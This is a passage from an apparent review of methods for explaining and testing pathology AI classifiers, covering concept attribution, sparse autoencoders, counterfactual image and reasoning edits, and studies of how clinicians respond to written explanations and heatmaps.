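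Some losses were larger than the average. Without the residual, AUROC for a molecular subtype of breast cancer fell from 0.92 to 0.86. When the team applied the same classifiers to slides from an outside collection, dropping the residual lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 for that subtype and from 0.80 to 0.68 for a molecular property of colon cancer. AUROC also depends only on how the slides rank. If the residual added 2 to every slide's score, dropping it would leave AUROC unchanged but change many diagnoses. The team found that the version without a residual needs a new threshold for making decisions. Printing the residual next to each text would be easy and would let readers see when the words cover only a small part of the score.

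The explanation can attribute the effect of ink to the wrong term instead of leaving it in the residual. Suppose the bank in the four-number example also contained "pigment", with an embedding that pointed along the fourth number. Its amount would be 0.5 and its contribution 1.50, by far the largest, while the residual would shrink to 0.37. The sum would look more complete, but the explanation would attribute an effect of ink on the glass to pigment in the tissue. With 989 terms available, some term will often point partly towards a feature that has no name of its own, so a small residual doesn't prove that the names are right.

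Averaging and summarising lose more information. A term that adds 1.5 to the score on one slide in ten has the same average contribution as a term that adds 0.15 on every slide, so a shortcut that affects a minority of slides can rank near the bottom of the list. The attention weights have already merged the patches by this stage, so the text can't describe how features are arranged across the slide.

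The average also depends on which slides are included. For basal-like breast cancer, the F1 of SCOPE's text fell from 0.52 on the original slides to 0.31 on the outside collection. The new text mentioned bacteria and fungi. The classifier was the same, so every term had the same slope and only the amounts had changed. Someone comparing the two texts might think they described different classifiers.

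### Reading concepts from attention

SAGE avoids SCOPE's need for a classifier built on a vision-language model. Lamane, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, explain frozen models that predict how long cancer patients will survive. They use 25 concepts chosen with a pathologist's guidance, including necrosis, lymphocytes and angiogenesis (the growth of blood vessels). A separate vision-language model computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between patch i and concept j. The survival model supplies the attention weights aᵢ, and the slide's score for the concept is

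Sⱼ = a₁s₁ⱼ + a₂s₂ⱼ + … + a_N s_Nⱼ

The team then computes the rank correlation between Sⱼ and the model's predicted survival across all patients with one type of cancer. A positive correlation means the model tends to predict longer survival when it attends to tissue resembling that concept.

Across seven cancers, necrosis had the strongest average association with shorter predicted survival, as a pathologist would expect. In kidney cancer, the concept of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, had a correlation of 0.83 with longer predicted survival. This fits earlier findings that kidney tumours with many vessels have a better outlook. High cell density was also associated with longer predicted survival on average. The concept's name was misleading because it could suggest crowded cancer cells, which would be expected to shorten survival. When the team examined patches with high attention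 and high density scores, they found crowds of immune cells.

The formula for Sⱼ includes the model's attention but not the later weights that turn the pooled embedding into a prediction. If a model attends to patches with both ink and necrosis, necrosis can correlate with its predictions even when only the ink affects them. SCOPE uses the later weights to calculate each term's contribution, so it can at least give a term with no effect a contribution of zero. Lamane and colleagues describe their associations as "hypothesis-generating rather than causal".

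They also repeated the analysis with equal weights for all patches to check how much the attention matters, and the same trends appeared. Attention strengthened the correlation for 75% of the 175 combinations of concept and cancer, but the average gain across all 175 was only 0.07. Most of SAGE's output could therefore come from the tissue on the slides, regardless of what the model attends to.

To show that their concepts contain enough information, the team trained a survival model on the concept similarities alone. It matched the model trained on image embeddings, with an average C-index of 0.625 for both. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, so random guessing would score about 0.5. With MUSK as the vision-language model, however, the C-index for kidney cancer fell from 0.740 with image embeddings to 0.595 with similarities. The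 team computed a separate similarity for 22 phrasings of each of the 25 concepts, which makes 550 numbers for each patch. As with TQx, so many similarities may carry much more information about the image than the 25 concept names suggest. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the original model used the concepts.

### Finding features first and naming them later

SCOPE and SAGE can express only what their vocabularies contain. Other methods find recurring patterns in the embeddings, which pathologists then identify. *CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) did this for a slide classifier that predicts HPV status in head and neck cancer. It grouped the classifier's internal patch embeddings into ten clusters, giving more influence to patches with high attention. Clinicians then looked at the most typical patches in the clusters. They recognised basaloid carcinoma in one, which was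 more common in HPV-positive slides, and keratinising carcinoma in another, which was more common in HPV-negative slides. Others contained inflammatory cells or connective tissue.

These names are more reliable than SCOPE's for the same disease because people chose them while looking at the images, and no clinician would call a throat tumour a skin cancer after seeing these. However, the paper shows example patches from only five of the ten clusters, chosen partly because they were easy to identify. Some of its slides also have blue pen marks, which the team tells readers to disregard. Examples from all ten clusters would make it easy to see whether any cluster consists of inked patches.

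To check whether the clusters retained the classifier's information, Qin and colleagues described each slide by the share of its patches in each cluster. A simple rule based on these ten numbers had an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.89 when the clusters were formed without attention, compared with 0.86 for the classifier. They also computed a "recovery score", which compares overall accuracy, precision and similar measures rather than predictions on individual slides. Two classifiers that are each right on 80 of 100 slides can disagree on as many as 40, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the clusters reproduce the classifier's decisions. In their later paper on *SCALE*, members of the same group call concept methods of this kind "largely associational".

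Ten clusters are few for all the variety in tissue. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands of features, and several of them can be active in one patch. It is a small network that converts an embedding z into a longer list of features h and then back into an approximation ẑ:

h = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

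This is close to SCOPE's formula. The columns of W_d take the place of the term embeddings, but they are learned during training and have no names. With a linear classifier, each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated as in SCOPE.

An early study, *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024), found that individual features corresponded to single biological concepts. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026), extended the approach to over 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. Their system, PICASSO, has about 10,000 features, compared with 12,288 in SCALE's autoencoder. Thirty active PICASSO features are enough to explain over 80% of the variation in the embeddings. Pathologists identified PICASSO features for lymphocytes, spindle-shaped cells and folds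 in the tissue. Because nobody has to list concepts such as folds in advance, this approach is better suited than SCOPE to finding unexpected shortcuts, but someone has to examine and name the features.

Some features have no name in pathology. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on prostate samples scanned on two scanners. They ranked its 3,840 features by how well each helped to tell the scanners apart, set the highest-ranked to zero, and trained a classifier to predict whether the cancer would return. On tissue prepared or scanned in ways absent from the classifier's training data, removing 3,500 features worked best, raising the average AUROC from 0.609 to 0.622. The gain is small and didn't appear in every dataset, but the experiment shows that embeddings contain information about the scanner. SCOPE's tissue terms can't describe this information,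 so it would have to go into the residual or be mislabeled as a tissue feature.

In *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues (2026) had pathologists name features from a survival model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The pathologists had no textbook answer to match. The team trained the model on 720 patients to separate those who died within 180 days from those who lived at least 360. The task is hard, and the AUROC was 0.67. The model scores each patch and adds the scores, weighted by attention, so the team could pick out the patches that counted most towards either outcome. A sparse autoencoder then sorted these patches into visual patterns, which left the pathologists a manageable number to name.

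Three neuropathologists arranged the patterns into seven groups. Some were established signs of a better or worse outlook. Others were unexpected, and Redlich and colleagues think these may reflect differences in surgery rather than in the tumour. A benchmark like MorphoRecoveryBench would count those patterns as errors, although a hospital would want to know about them before using the model.

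## Tests that change the image or the text

When a pathologist names a feature that seems to drive a classifier, the direct check is to change that feature, leave the rest of the image alone and run the classifier again. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for high-grade cancer on image x, and let x′ be the same image with smaller nuclei. A caption that attributes the diagnosis to "enlarged nuclei" then implies

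f(x′) < f(x)

This prediction may be false even if the caption agrees with a textbook. To test whether ink on a slide affects the classifier, researchers only need to wipe it off and scan the slide again. They can't remove enlarged nuclei this way, so they either find real tissue that differs in nuclear size or generate an altered image.

### Removing and sliding real tissue

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a method that adds patches to a slide or removes them and records how the prediction changes. HIPPO showed that classifiers that detect the spread of breast cancer may overlook small tumours and that tissue without tumour can mislead them. Attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

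The formula for attention pooling shows one way this can happen. Suppose a patch has attention weight a and would score p on its own, and the whole slide scores s. Removing the patch leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged, so the new score is

(s − ap) / (1 − a)

If the brightest patch has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 1, and the other patches also average 1, the slide scores 1 before the patch is removed and (1 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 1 afterward. The score stays the same even though the patch supports the diagnosis, because the rest of the slide supports it equally well.

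Removing a patch from a slide tests the effect of everything in it at once. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) wanted to test statements about features instead. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language that predicts a model's output, which makes a heatmap a measurement rather than an explanation.

The team chose an existing classifier that estimates risk from H&E slides of colorectal cancer. Its developers' analyses suggested that it gives higher scores to poorly differentiated tumour and to tumour invading fat, and lower scores to well-differentiated tissue and organised immune infiltration. To test this, they built a slide viewer that runs the classifier on any patch the user selects. The user finds a boundary between two kinds of tissue and slides the window a short distance, so that each overlapping patch includes more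 of the feature being tested.

| Feature entering the window | Predicted change in risk score | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Lower | Higher |
| Lymphocytes | Lower | Higher |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Higher | Higher |

The team often found very high scores for glands, and the result for fat was highly consistent. Lymphocytes had low scores in many other places, so the claim about them seems to hold only in some surroundings.

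Using real tissue avoids distortions from an image generator. But moving the window to take in glands on one side also removes connective tissue on the other, and either change could raise the score. The user also picks the locations, which may not be representative. One counterexample is enough to refute "lymphocytes always lower the score", but finding out whether they usually do would require a random sample of locations.

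### How well an explanation predicts the output

Schirris and colleagues also measured how well a whole explanation works. The language model GPT-4o wrote a description of each patch. It then received the description and a candidate explanation, and predicted whether the classifier's score would be high or low. The test used 132 hand-picked patches from 15 slides. These are the AUROCs:

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
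|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lymphocytes raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, lymphocytes lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing when given the nonsense explanation, and reversing the sensible one reversed the result, so it evidently followed the text. The detailed explanation helped no more than a single line about tumour cells and lymphocytes. Only about eight of the 29 extreme patches had low scores, too few to distinguish 0.77 from 0.79.

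An explanation can also predict a classifier's output without naming what the classifier uses. On the ink detector's training slides, "severe dysplasia raises the score" would predict nearly every output correctly, because ink and dysplasia almost always occur together. The measure tests faithfulness only when the images include some with only ink and some with only dysplasia. Such images are rare for most tissue features, which is the main reason to generate them.

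### Edits that flip a prediction

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image that shows what would have to change for the classifier's output to change. Many methods use the classifier to find the alteration, and people then name it.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) altered images to explain classifiers for eight tasks in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. The images were photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Their generator, StylEx, learns to rebuild each image so that the classifier gives the copy the same output as the original. Software then varies each of the generator's internal controls and keeps those that change the prediction most. The controls have no names, so a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists looked at the altered images and described what had changed.

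Some controls changed features that doctors would expect, such as the spokes of a cataract or the size of the heart. For a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye, one control thickened the eyeliner, which raised the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of being female. The panel suspected that the classifier had learned to associate make-up with low haemoglobin because the condition is common in women of reproductive age. A clinician describing the eye would have had little reason to mention eyeliner, just as a pathologist has little reason to mention ink.

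The edit shows that this classifier responds to eyeliner, but not that eyeliner affects the blood. The panel could not describe every change, and Lang and colleagues warn that large edits can produce unrealistic images. *TACE* (2024) objects that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ, well beyond the smallest meaningful change. StylEx also works best on images taken in a standard way, such as eye photographs, which always have the eye in the middle. A patch of tissue has no fixed layout.

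For histology, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In their system, MoPaDi, an encoder converts a patch into an embedding z of 512 numbers, and a classifier uses these numbers to make its prediction. The system finds the direction d that raises the score for the other class and computes

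ẑ = z + 512αd

where α sets the strength of the edit. The diffusion model then redraws the patch from ẑ, starting from a noise version of the original so that unrelated details survive.

For two types of lung cancer, 98.8% of the edited patches switched class at α = 0.06. A high rate is expected because the system computes the direction to produce the switch, so the content of the edits is more informative. Three pathologists compared original and edited patches using a checklist. When squamous cell carcinoma became adenocarcinoma, they saw glands and mucin appear while keratin and the bridges between cells faded.

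Some patches kept squamous features after the classifier's prediction changed. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may give more weight to other features. A caption that cited one of the remaining squamous features as the reason for the original diagnosis would have described the tissue correctly, but that feature was not enough to maintain the diagnosis.

A checklist of tissue features has no box for a scanner's tint, and many edits did change the colour. The team saw this in a classifier for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in colorectal cancer. To separate colour from structure, they made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original tissue in the new colours (x_c) and one with the new tissue in the original colours (x_t). If x′ is the fully edited patch, the share of the change due to colour is

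½[(f(x_c) − f(x)) + (f(x′) − f(x_t))]

Suppose the original patch scores −2, the recoloured patch −1, the restructured patch 4 and the patch with both edits 7. Changing the colour adds 1 to the score of the original patch and 3 to that of the restructured patch, so colour accounts for the average, 2, of the total change of 9. Structure accounts for the other 7. In the experiment, edits towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9, with median shares of 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for colour. The split is approximate because the software cannot separate stain from tissue perfectly, but it provides information that the checklist could not.

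MoPaDi uses classifiers built on its own embeddings to guide its edits. A hospital could run a different classifier on the edited patches but couldn't use that classifier to guide the edits. For microsatellite instability, the predictions of three independent classifiers shifted in the intended direction. But these classifiers had learned from the same training slides, so they could rely on the same shortcut.

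*SCALE* extends editing to whole slides. It edits the patches that have the highest attention in the classifier and reruns the classifier as the edited area grows. Across 134 slides, the amount of tissue it had to change varied widely. When it turned normal colon into tumour, the predicted probability of cancer came close to 100% after about 6% of the patches had changed. When it turned HPV-negative throat cancer into HPV-positive, the predicted probability of HPV-positive cancer passed 50% only after half the patches had changed, and reached only about 70% when all of them had. A caption that says "basaloid cells" leaves out how widespread they must be to change the classifier's prediction.

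For prostate cancer, editing about 1% of the patches from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5 raised the classifier's predicted probability of pattern 5 above 90%. The classifier may be correctly detecting a small area of aggressive tumour or reacting to traces left by the generator. Redrawing the same patches as pattern 4 would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Edits that start from a name

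A caption names a feature, so the edit should start from that name. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, do this for chest X-rays. They fit concept vectors in an autoencoder's embedding space and move an X-ray's embedding along them, much as the skin cancer experiment did with tissue. They don't run a diagnostic classifier on the results, so the edits show how the autoencoder represents a finding, but not whether any diagnosis depends on it.

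Maksudov and colleagues measured how much the changed pixels overlapped with the marked position of each finding, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an enlarged heart, their best version scored 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Latent Shift, an earlier method that follows a classifier. For a partly collapsed lung, it scored 0.04 and Latent Shift scored 0.10. Both methods scored close to zero for small nodules. The researchers often saw no meaningful change for small findings, which they attribute to the autoencoder's poor reproduction of fine detail and to the findings' varying position. Nuclei are also small and scattered, so a histology test has to confirm that the edit appears in the image.

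*CPathOGen* includes that check. Its generator, trained on 1.4 million patches of breast cancer, takes a map of where each type of cell lies and 16 numbers for the size, shape and colour of the nuclei. To enlarge the nuclei, the user raises the numbers for area and perimeter, then regenerates the patch from the same map and starting noise. Nucleus detectors then measure the resulting nuclei. When the requested size rose in steps, the measured size usually rose too, including with two detectors that were not used to build the generator.

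The edited patches then went to classifiers that assign breast cancer to one of four molecular subtypes. These are the shares of edits that changed the predicted subtype:

| Encoder | Nuclear size | Stain brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 39% | 29% |
| CTransPath | 32% | 37% | 15% |
| UNI2-h | 36% | 35% | 15% |

The last two columns show that the classifiers changed their answers about as often when only the stain became lighter or darker as when the nuclei changed size, and that turning the patch on its side changed at least 15% of answers. The nuclear-size figures therefore don't establish that nuclear size matters a great deal. They also combine the results for larger and smaller nuclei and count a change to any subtype, so they measure general sensitivity. Testing a caption requires checking whether the answer changes in the direction the caption implies.

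### When one edit changes several features

As with the skin images, an edit meant to change one feature often changes others. *SCALE* tried to steer single features of its sparse autoencoder, but this often produced unrelated changes or visible artefacts. It therefore moves each patch towards a complete example of the target tissue. The result is more coherent, but nuclei, glands and surrounding tissue may all change together.

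Changing only one feature, however, may produce tissue that matches no disease, such as huge nuclei in otherwise healthy glands. A classifier's response to tissue it would never be given in practice reveals little about its normal behaviour. Innani and colleagues warn that unconstrained edits can violate biological limits on the shape of nuclei or the organisation of tissue.

Expert review catches some of this, depending on what the experts are asked. In 55 of 60 assessments, pathologists rated SCALE's images as more plausible than those of two simpler methods, and in 58 of 60 they found the edited image closer to the target class than the original. Neither test was very hard to pass, since the simpler methods left seams or distortions and the original belonged to the other class. The test of MoPaDi was harder. Four raters judged whether single patches were real or generated, and they took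 41.7% of the generated patches for real. Even if a pathologist takes an image for real, it may contain regularities that a network can detect, so expert approval doesn't remove the need for a control edit.

### Editing a model's own reasoning

Some models write their findings before they answer, as RECAP-PATH does with breast tissue. A researcher can test these models by changing the text and keeping the image the same. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CoT-Mediate, in *Position, Not Provenance*, using questions about head scans, chest X-rays and abdominal CT. Each of two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, first wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another language model changed one finding in the reasoning, such as the size of a lesion, and worked out what answer the new text implied. The medical model then answered again, given the altered text.

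LLaVA-Med adopted the answer implied by the edited reasoning in 33.3% of cases when the reasoning was presented as outside evidence, and in 73.5% when it was placed where the model's own words would go. MedGemma's figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. As a control, the team reworded the reasoning without changing any finding, and at most 3.3% of answers changed. The answers therefore depended much more on the findings than on the wording.

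How often the edits worked depended on the kind of finding. With the text in the model's own position, edits to whether something was present worked most often, in 86.0% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. These rates are less impressive because a model asked whether there is a mass can copy the answer from a text that denies one. Edits to size worked in 72.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 63.5% for MedGemma, and swaps of left and right worked in only 17.2% and 47.4%.

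A model can follow its written reasoning faithfully and still be wrong about the image. The edited findings usually contradicted the image, which the model was still given. Presenting these findings as evidence lowered MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 71.8% to 47.6%. Replacing the image with a plain grey one made both models follow the text even more.

The method would apply directly to a histology model that writes a description before it classifies the image, although the percentages may differ. Histology captions often make claims about the size or presence of features, but left and right seldom matter within a patch. The test is pointless for a separate captioning model because the classifier never receives the caption.

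### Blank images and false rationales

A cruder test replaces the whole image with a blank one. In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) collected questions on images from biomedical publications, including radiology, microscopy and ordinary photographs. They gave five models about 1,500 of these questions, first with the image and then with a blank one. Each model lost roughly a quarter of its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fell from 72.0% to 54.9%.

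Scores for the written reasoning fell more, by 30% to 51%. A language model checks the text against a list of points in three groups: what the image shows, general medical knowledge, and the steps that connect the two. The score for each group is the share of points the text mentions multiplied by the share of those it gets right, and the overall score is the average of the three. With a blank image, the score for what the image shows fell by 41% to 76%, but the score for medical knowledge fell by only 19% to 26%.

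A sentence such as "high-grade tumours have enlarged nuclei" is therefore poor evidence that a model examined the nuclei, because the model could write the same sentence without an image. The test shows that the image as a whole matters, but it would give the same result whether the model used the nuclei or the ink. The figures also combine all types of image, so the loss of a quarter may not apply to histology. In the pathology test by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues described earlier, SlideChat lost less than four percentage points when a blank image replaced the slide.

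*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image and adds misleading text. Its images come from 12,500 examinations of cancer patients by PET/CT, which combines a scan of a radioactive tracer with a CT scan. A model receives an image and a statement and judges whether they agree. The statements follow the order in which a radiologist works, from the part of the body to any lesion, its features and the diagnosis. The team makes some statements false by, for example, naming an organ from another region or changing a lesion's size.

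In some tests, the researchers also attached a rationale to the statement. Plausible but false rationales made the models considerably more prone to error, even though the image contradicted the text. PET/CT shows tracer uptake across the body but nothing as small as a nucleus, so the error rates don't apply directly to tissue images. But the weakness is in how models weigh text against an image, so it could well affect a model that checks histology captions. It would be sensible to give such a model only the claim, such as "the nuclei are enlarged", without the argument for it.

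### A test for "enlarged nuclei"

Suppose a classifier labels a patch of breast tissue as high grade, and the caption reads "high grade, with enlarged nuclei". The team wants to test whether the size of the nuclei raised the classifier's score. Before editing the image, they write down their prediction that shrinking the nuclei to a normal size will lower the score by at least 1, and that the control edits will lower it much less.

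For the main edit, the team uses a generator like CPathOGen to shrink the nuclei without changing their number, position, shape or colour. The team then uses two nucleus detectors, neither of which was used to build the generator, to confirm that nuclear area has decreased and the other measurements haven't changed. A pathologist who doesn't know the purpose of the edit checks that the patch still looks like tissue.

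There are two controls. In one, the generator redraws the patch without changing anything, which shows the effect of the generator itself. In the other, it redraws the patch with a lighter stain. Invented results for one patch might be:

| Version of the patch | Score | Probability of high grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 2.2 | 90% |
| Redrawn, nothing changed | 1.8 | 86% |
| Redrawn, lighter stain | 1.7 | 85% |
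| Redrawn, smaller nuclei | 0.0 | 50% |

Relative to the unchanged redrawn patch, smaller nuclei lower the score by 1.8 and a lighter stain lowers it by 0.1, so the prediction holds. This is the right comparison because redrawing alone lowers the score by 0.4, and a comparison with the original scan would wrongly attribute that drop to the smaller nuclei. The team uses scores because probabilities near 100% hardly change. When the score drops from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

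The team then repeats the test on patches from many patients and tries the reverse edit, enlarging the nuclei in low-grade patches, where the score should rise. The possible results have different meanings:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The score falls with smaller nuclei and barely moves with the controls | The classifier responds to nuclear size, or to something that changed with it and escaped the detectors |
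| The score doesn't move | The caption may be true of the tissue, but this diagnosis did not depend on nuclear size alone |
| The score falls about equally with smaller nuclei and a lighter stain | The classifier is sensitive to stain or to editing in general, and the claim remains open |
| The score rises with smaller nuclei | The caption is wrong about this classifier |
| The detectors find no shrinkage, or find other changes | The edit failed and the result doesn't count |

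An edit that leaves the score unchanged doesn't prove that the classifier doesn't use the edited feature. If the classifier returns high grade whenever the nuclei are either enlarged or crowded, shrinking them in a crowded patch will have no effect, even though the classifier uses size. The team should therefore also thin out the nuclei, first alone and then together with the shrinking. If only the combined edit lowers the score, either feature was enough on its own. If the combined edit also has little or no effect, the team should look for a cause outside the caption. In the invented example of the inked slide, removing the dysplasia would lower the probability only from 90% to 88%.

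The captioning model should also describe the edited patch. If the caption still mentions enlarged nuclei after the detectors have confirmed that the nuclei shrank, the phrase probably came from something else in the image, or the model produces it by default. If the phrase disappears and the classifier's score also falls, the caption is a useful guide to how this classifier responds to nuclear size, even if the two models share no information. A hospital that replaced the classifier would have to run the test again.

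Editing one patch is rarely enough to change the prediction for a whole slide. When CPathOGen changed the size of nuclei in one of 16 patches from a patient, fewer than 1% of survival predictions crossed the 50% mark. The team would have to start with the patches with the most attention, as SCALE does, and edit more of them until the score falls or no enlarged nuclei remain.

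## How doctors respond to written explanations

A pathologist reading a caption at work usually can't edit the image to test whether the caption matches what the classifier uses, as researchers can. The caption's effect on the patient then depends on what the pathologist does with it.

Studies of doctors have measured four outcomes: whether they like an explanation, whether they trust the system more, whether they diagnose more accurately, and whether they notice when the system is wrong. Studies with pathologists have mostly measured only the first two, which can be done with a questionnaire. For example, pathologists graded the writing in the retrieval-guided captions and SCOPE's texts but did not use it to make a diagnosis.

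### Reasons for colorectal diagnoses

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) observed in *PathNarratives* that pathologists usually leave the reasons for their judgements out of reports and give them only when discussing a case with other doctors. To collect those reasons, the team had eight pathologists annotate 174 slides of colorectal tissue at two levels. At the decision level, the pathologists circled an area and named it, for example as an adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer) or an adenocarcinoma. At the reason level, they circled the features behind that judgement and chose labels such as "irregular arrangement of glands", or recorded a spoken explanation. The software also logged where on the slide they looked.

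The team drew up a fixed list of 77 reasons because free text varied so much. One pathologist called a feature a "gland fused with a sieve" and another called it a "sieve hole", and interviews confirmed that they meant the same thing. Annotating the reasons on a slide took 46 minutes on average, compared with less than two minutes for the broad diagnosis alone. A tool for labelling groups of similar areas together later cut the annotation time considerably.

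The captioning model first uses an image network to sort patches into normal tissue, adenoma and adenocarcinoma. It then groups neighbouring abnormal patches into areas, and a transformer writes a caption for each area from the features of its patches. The captions scored 0.56 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words. When a second pathologist annotated 18 of the slides, the two doctors' descriptions had an average BLEU-1 of 0.78.

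In one published example, the model generated a fluent caption with a wrong diagnosis. The pathologist had recorded a low-grade adenoma whose nuclei kept their normal orientation. The caption instead described greatly reduced cytoplasm, disintegrating nuclei, thickened chromatin and a sieve-like pattern, and gave a diagnosis of moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma. The described findings fit this diagnosis, so a reader would find no contradiction in the text. The caption had a BLEU-4 score of zero, but a doctor using the system on a new slide would have no reference text to compare it with.

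In the collaboration trial, the same eight pathologists viewed the system's output for a test slide and rated their trust in it. Their average rating rose from 3.88 to 4.63 when they could see the classification results drawn on the slide. In a second comparison, the average rose from 4.25 to 4.38 when the team added written reasons and a heatmap of viewing behaviour.

If each pathologist gave one whole-number rating, the second increase amounts to one pathologist raising their rating by one point. It also combines the effects of the text and the heatmap. The raters had annotated the training data, which may have made them more favourable to the system. The team did not measure whether the captions improved anyone's diagnosis, or ask the pathologists to diagnose the adenoma that the model had classified as cancer.

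### Pathologists' ratings of heatmaps

Other studies have asked pathologists about heatmaps instead of text. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of clinicians, including *The explainability paradox* (Evans and colleagues, 2022). Evans and colleagues showed 31 pathologists and other pathology professionals heatmaps of the areas that made a prediction more or less certain. About 70% agreed that the explanations increased their trust, about 10% disagreed, and the rest were undecided. These answers reflect how participants felt about the system, so they don't show whether it deserved the extra trust.

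*Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 15 pathologists at a hospital in Augsburg, Germany, compared five kinds of heatmap for a network that grades prostate cancer. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations on ten slides. They agreed in 29 evaluations that the heatmaps were helpful, and in 27 that the heatmaps made the system more trustworthy. They preferred Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, to methods that mark scattered pixels.

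A software mistake inverted the general overlay for Grad-CAM, a closely related method, so it highlighted the areas to which the network had paid least attention. Grad-CAM still came second of the five methods. The pathologists also had a correct Grad-CAM overlay for each grade, which they preferred to the inverted one in 33 of the 44 evaluations, so the method's ranking may rest mostly on those overlays.

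Manz and colleagues chose slides that the network had generally graded correctly, so their study can't show whether any of the heatmaps would help a pathologist catch a wrong grade. They leave that question to later work. They also noticed that participants had trouble telling the network's classification apart from the explanation of it. Some took red, which marked high attention, to mean malignant tissue.

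### Convincing text with a wrong chest X-ray diagnosis

The most informative experiment on written explanations is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which tested 85 medical students and doctors who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 chest X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

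The suggestions came in blocks of 20 images, with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Kayser and colleagues selected the images so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. They told participants that each block used a different AI model, although the classifier was the same throughout.

A language network trained on sentences from radiologists' reports generated the explanations from the image features and the predicted label, much like captioning models that generate findings to accompany a classifier's diagnosis. Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. This rating does not measure how accurately the explanations reflect the classifier's reasons for its prediction.

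After finishing, participants ranked the four versions. The team also recorded how long they spent on each image:

| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% | 43.1 |
| None | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% | 39.6 |

Participants liked the text. On average, they also estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, even though both used the same classifier.

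Despite this preference, accuracy over all images did not differ significantly between the four versions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had only the text were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less often than those with both. The text-only participants tended to accept the wrong suggestion.

The effect was strongest when a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate text. Participants then agreed with the system about ten points more often than they did with no explanation. In one case, the system wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung) and gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly. An explanation for a wrong diagnosis can be mostly true because many visible signs occur in several diseases. Removing confabulations from a caption would therefore not be enough to protect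 readers, and might make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

Participants seem to have responded more to the presence of a written explanation than to its content. When a correct suggestion came with a relatively inaccurate explanation, participants with text did 6.6 points better than those with heatmaps, because they agreed with the system anyway. By contrast, among participants who correctly rejected a suggestion, those with less accurate heatmaps found them more useful, presumably because a bright patch in an irrelevant place was a sign that the system might be wrong.

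Text and heatmaps together worked best when a correct suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, participants who saw both were right 7.1 percentage points more often than those who saw only text and 4.5 points more often than those who saw only heatmaps. A heatmap may make a sentence easier to check by showing where to look.

Some of these effects were no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of statistical tests, although the combination still gave a significant gain when quality matched. The figures for wrong suggestions therefore deserve some caution. They come from about 510 judgements per version, six in each block of 20, all from one online session. The participants were not specialists, and a pathologist with 20 years' experience might be harder to mislead. A slide also has far more detail to check than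 a chest X-ray.

### Why average accuracy hides missed errors

A study that reports only overall accuracy can miss this kind of over-reliance. Let p be the share of cases in which the classifier is right. Suppose an explanation raises the doctor's agreement with it by a when it is right and by b when it is wrong. The doctor's accuracy then changes by

pa − (1 − p)b

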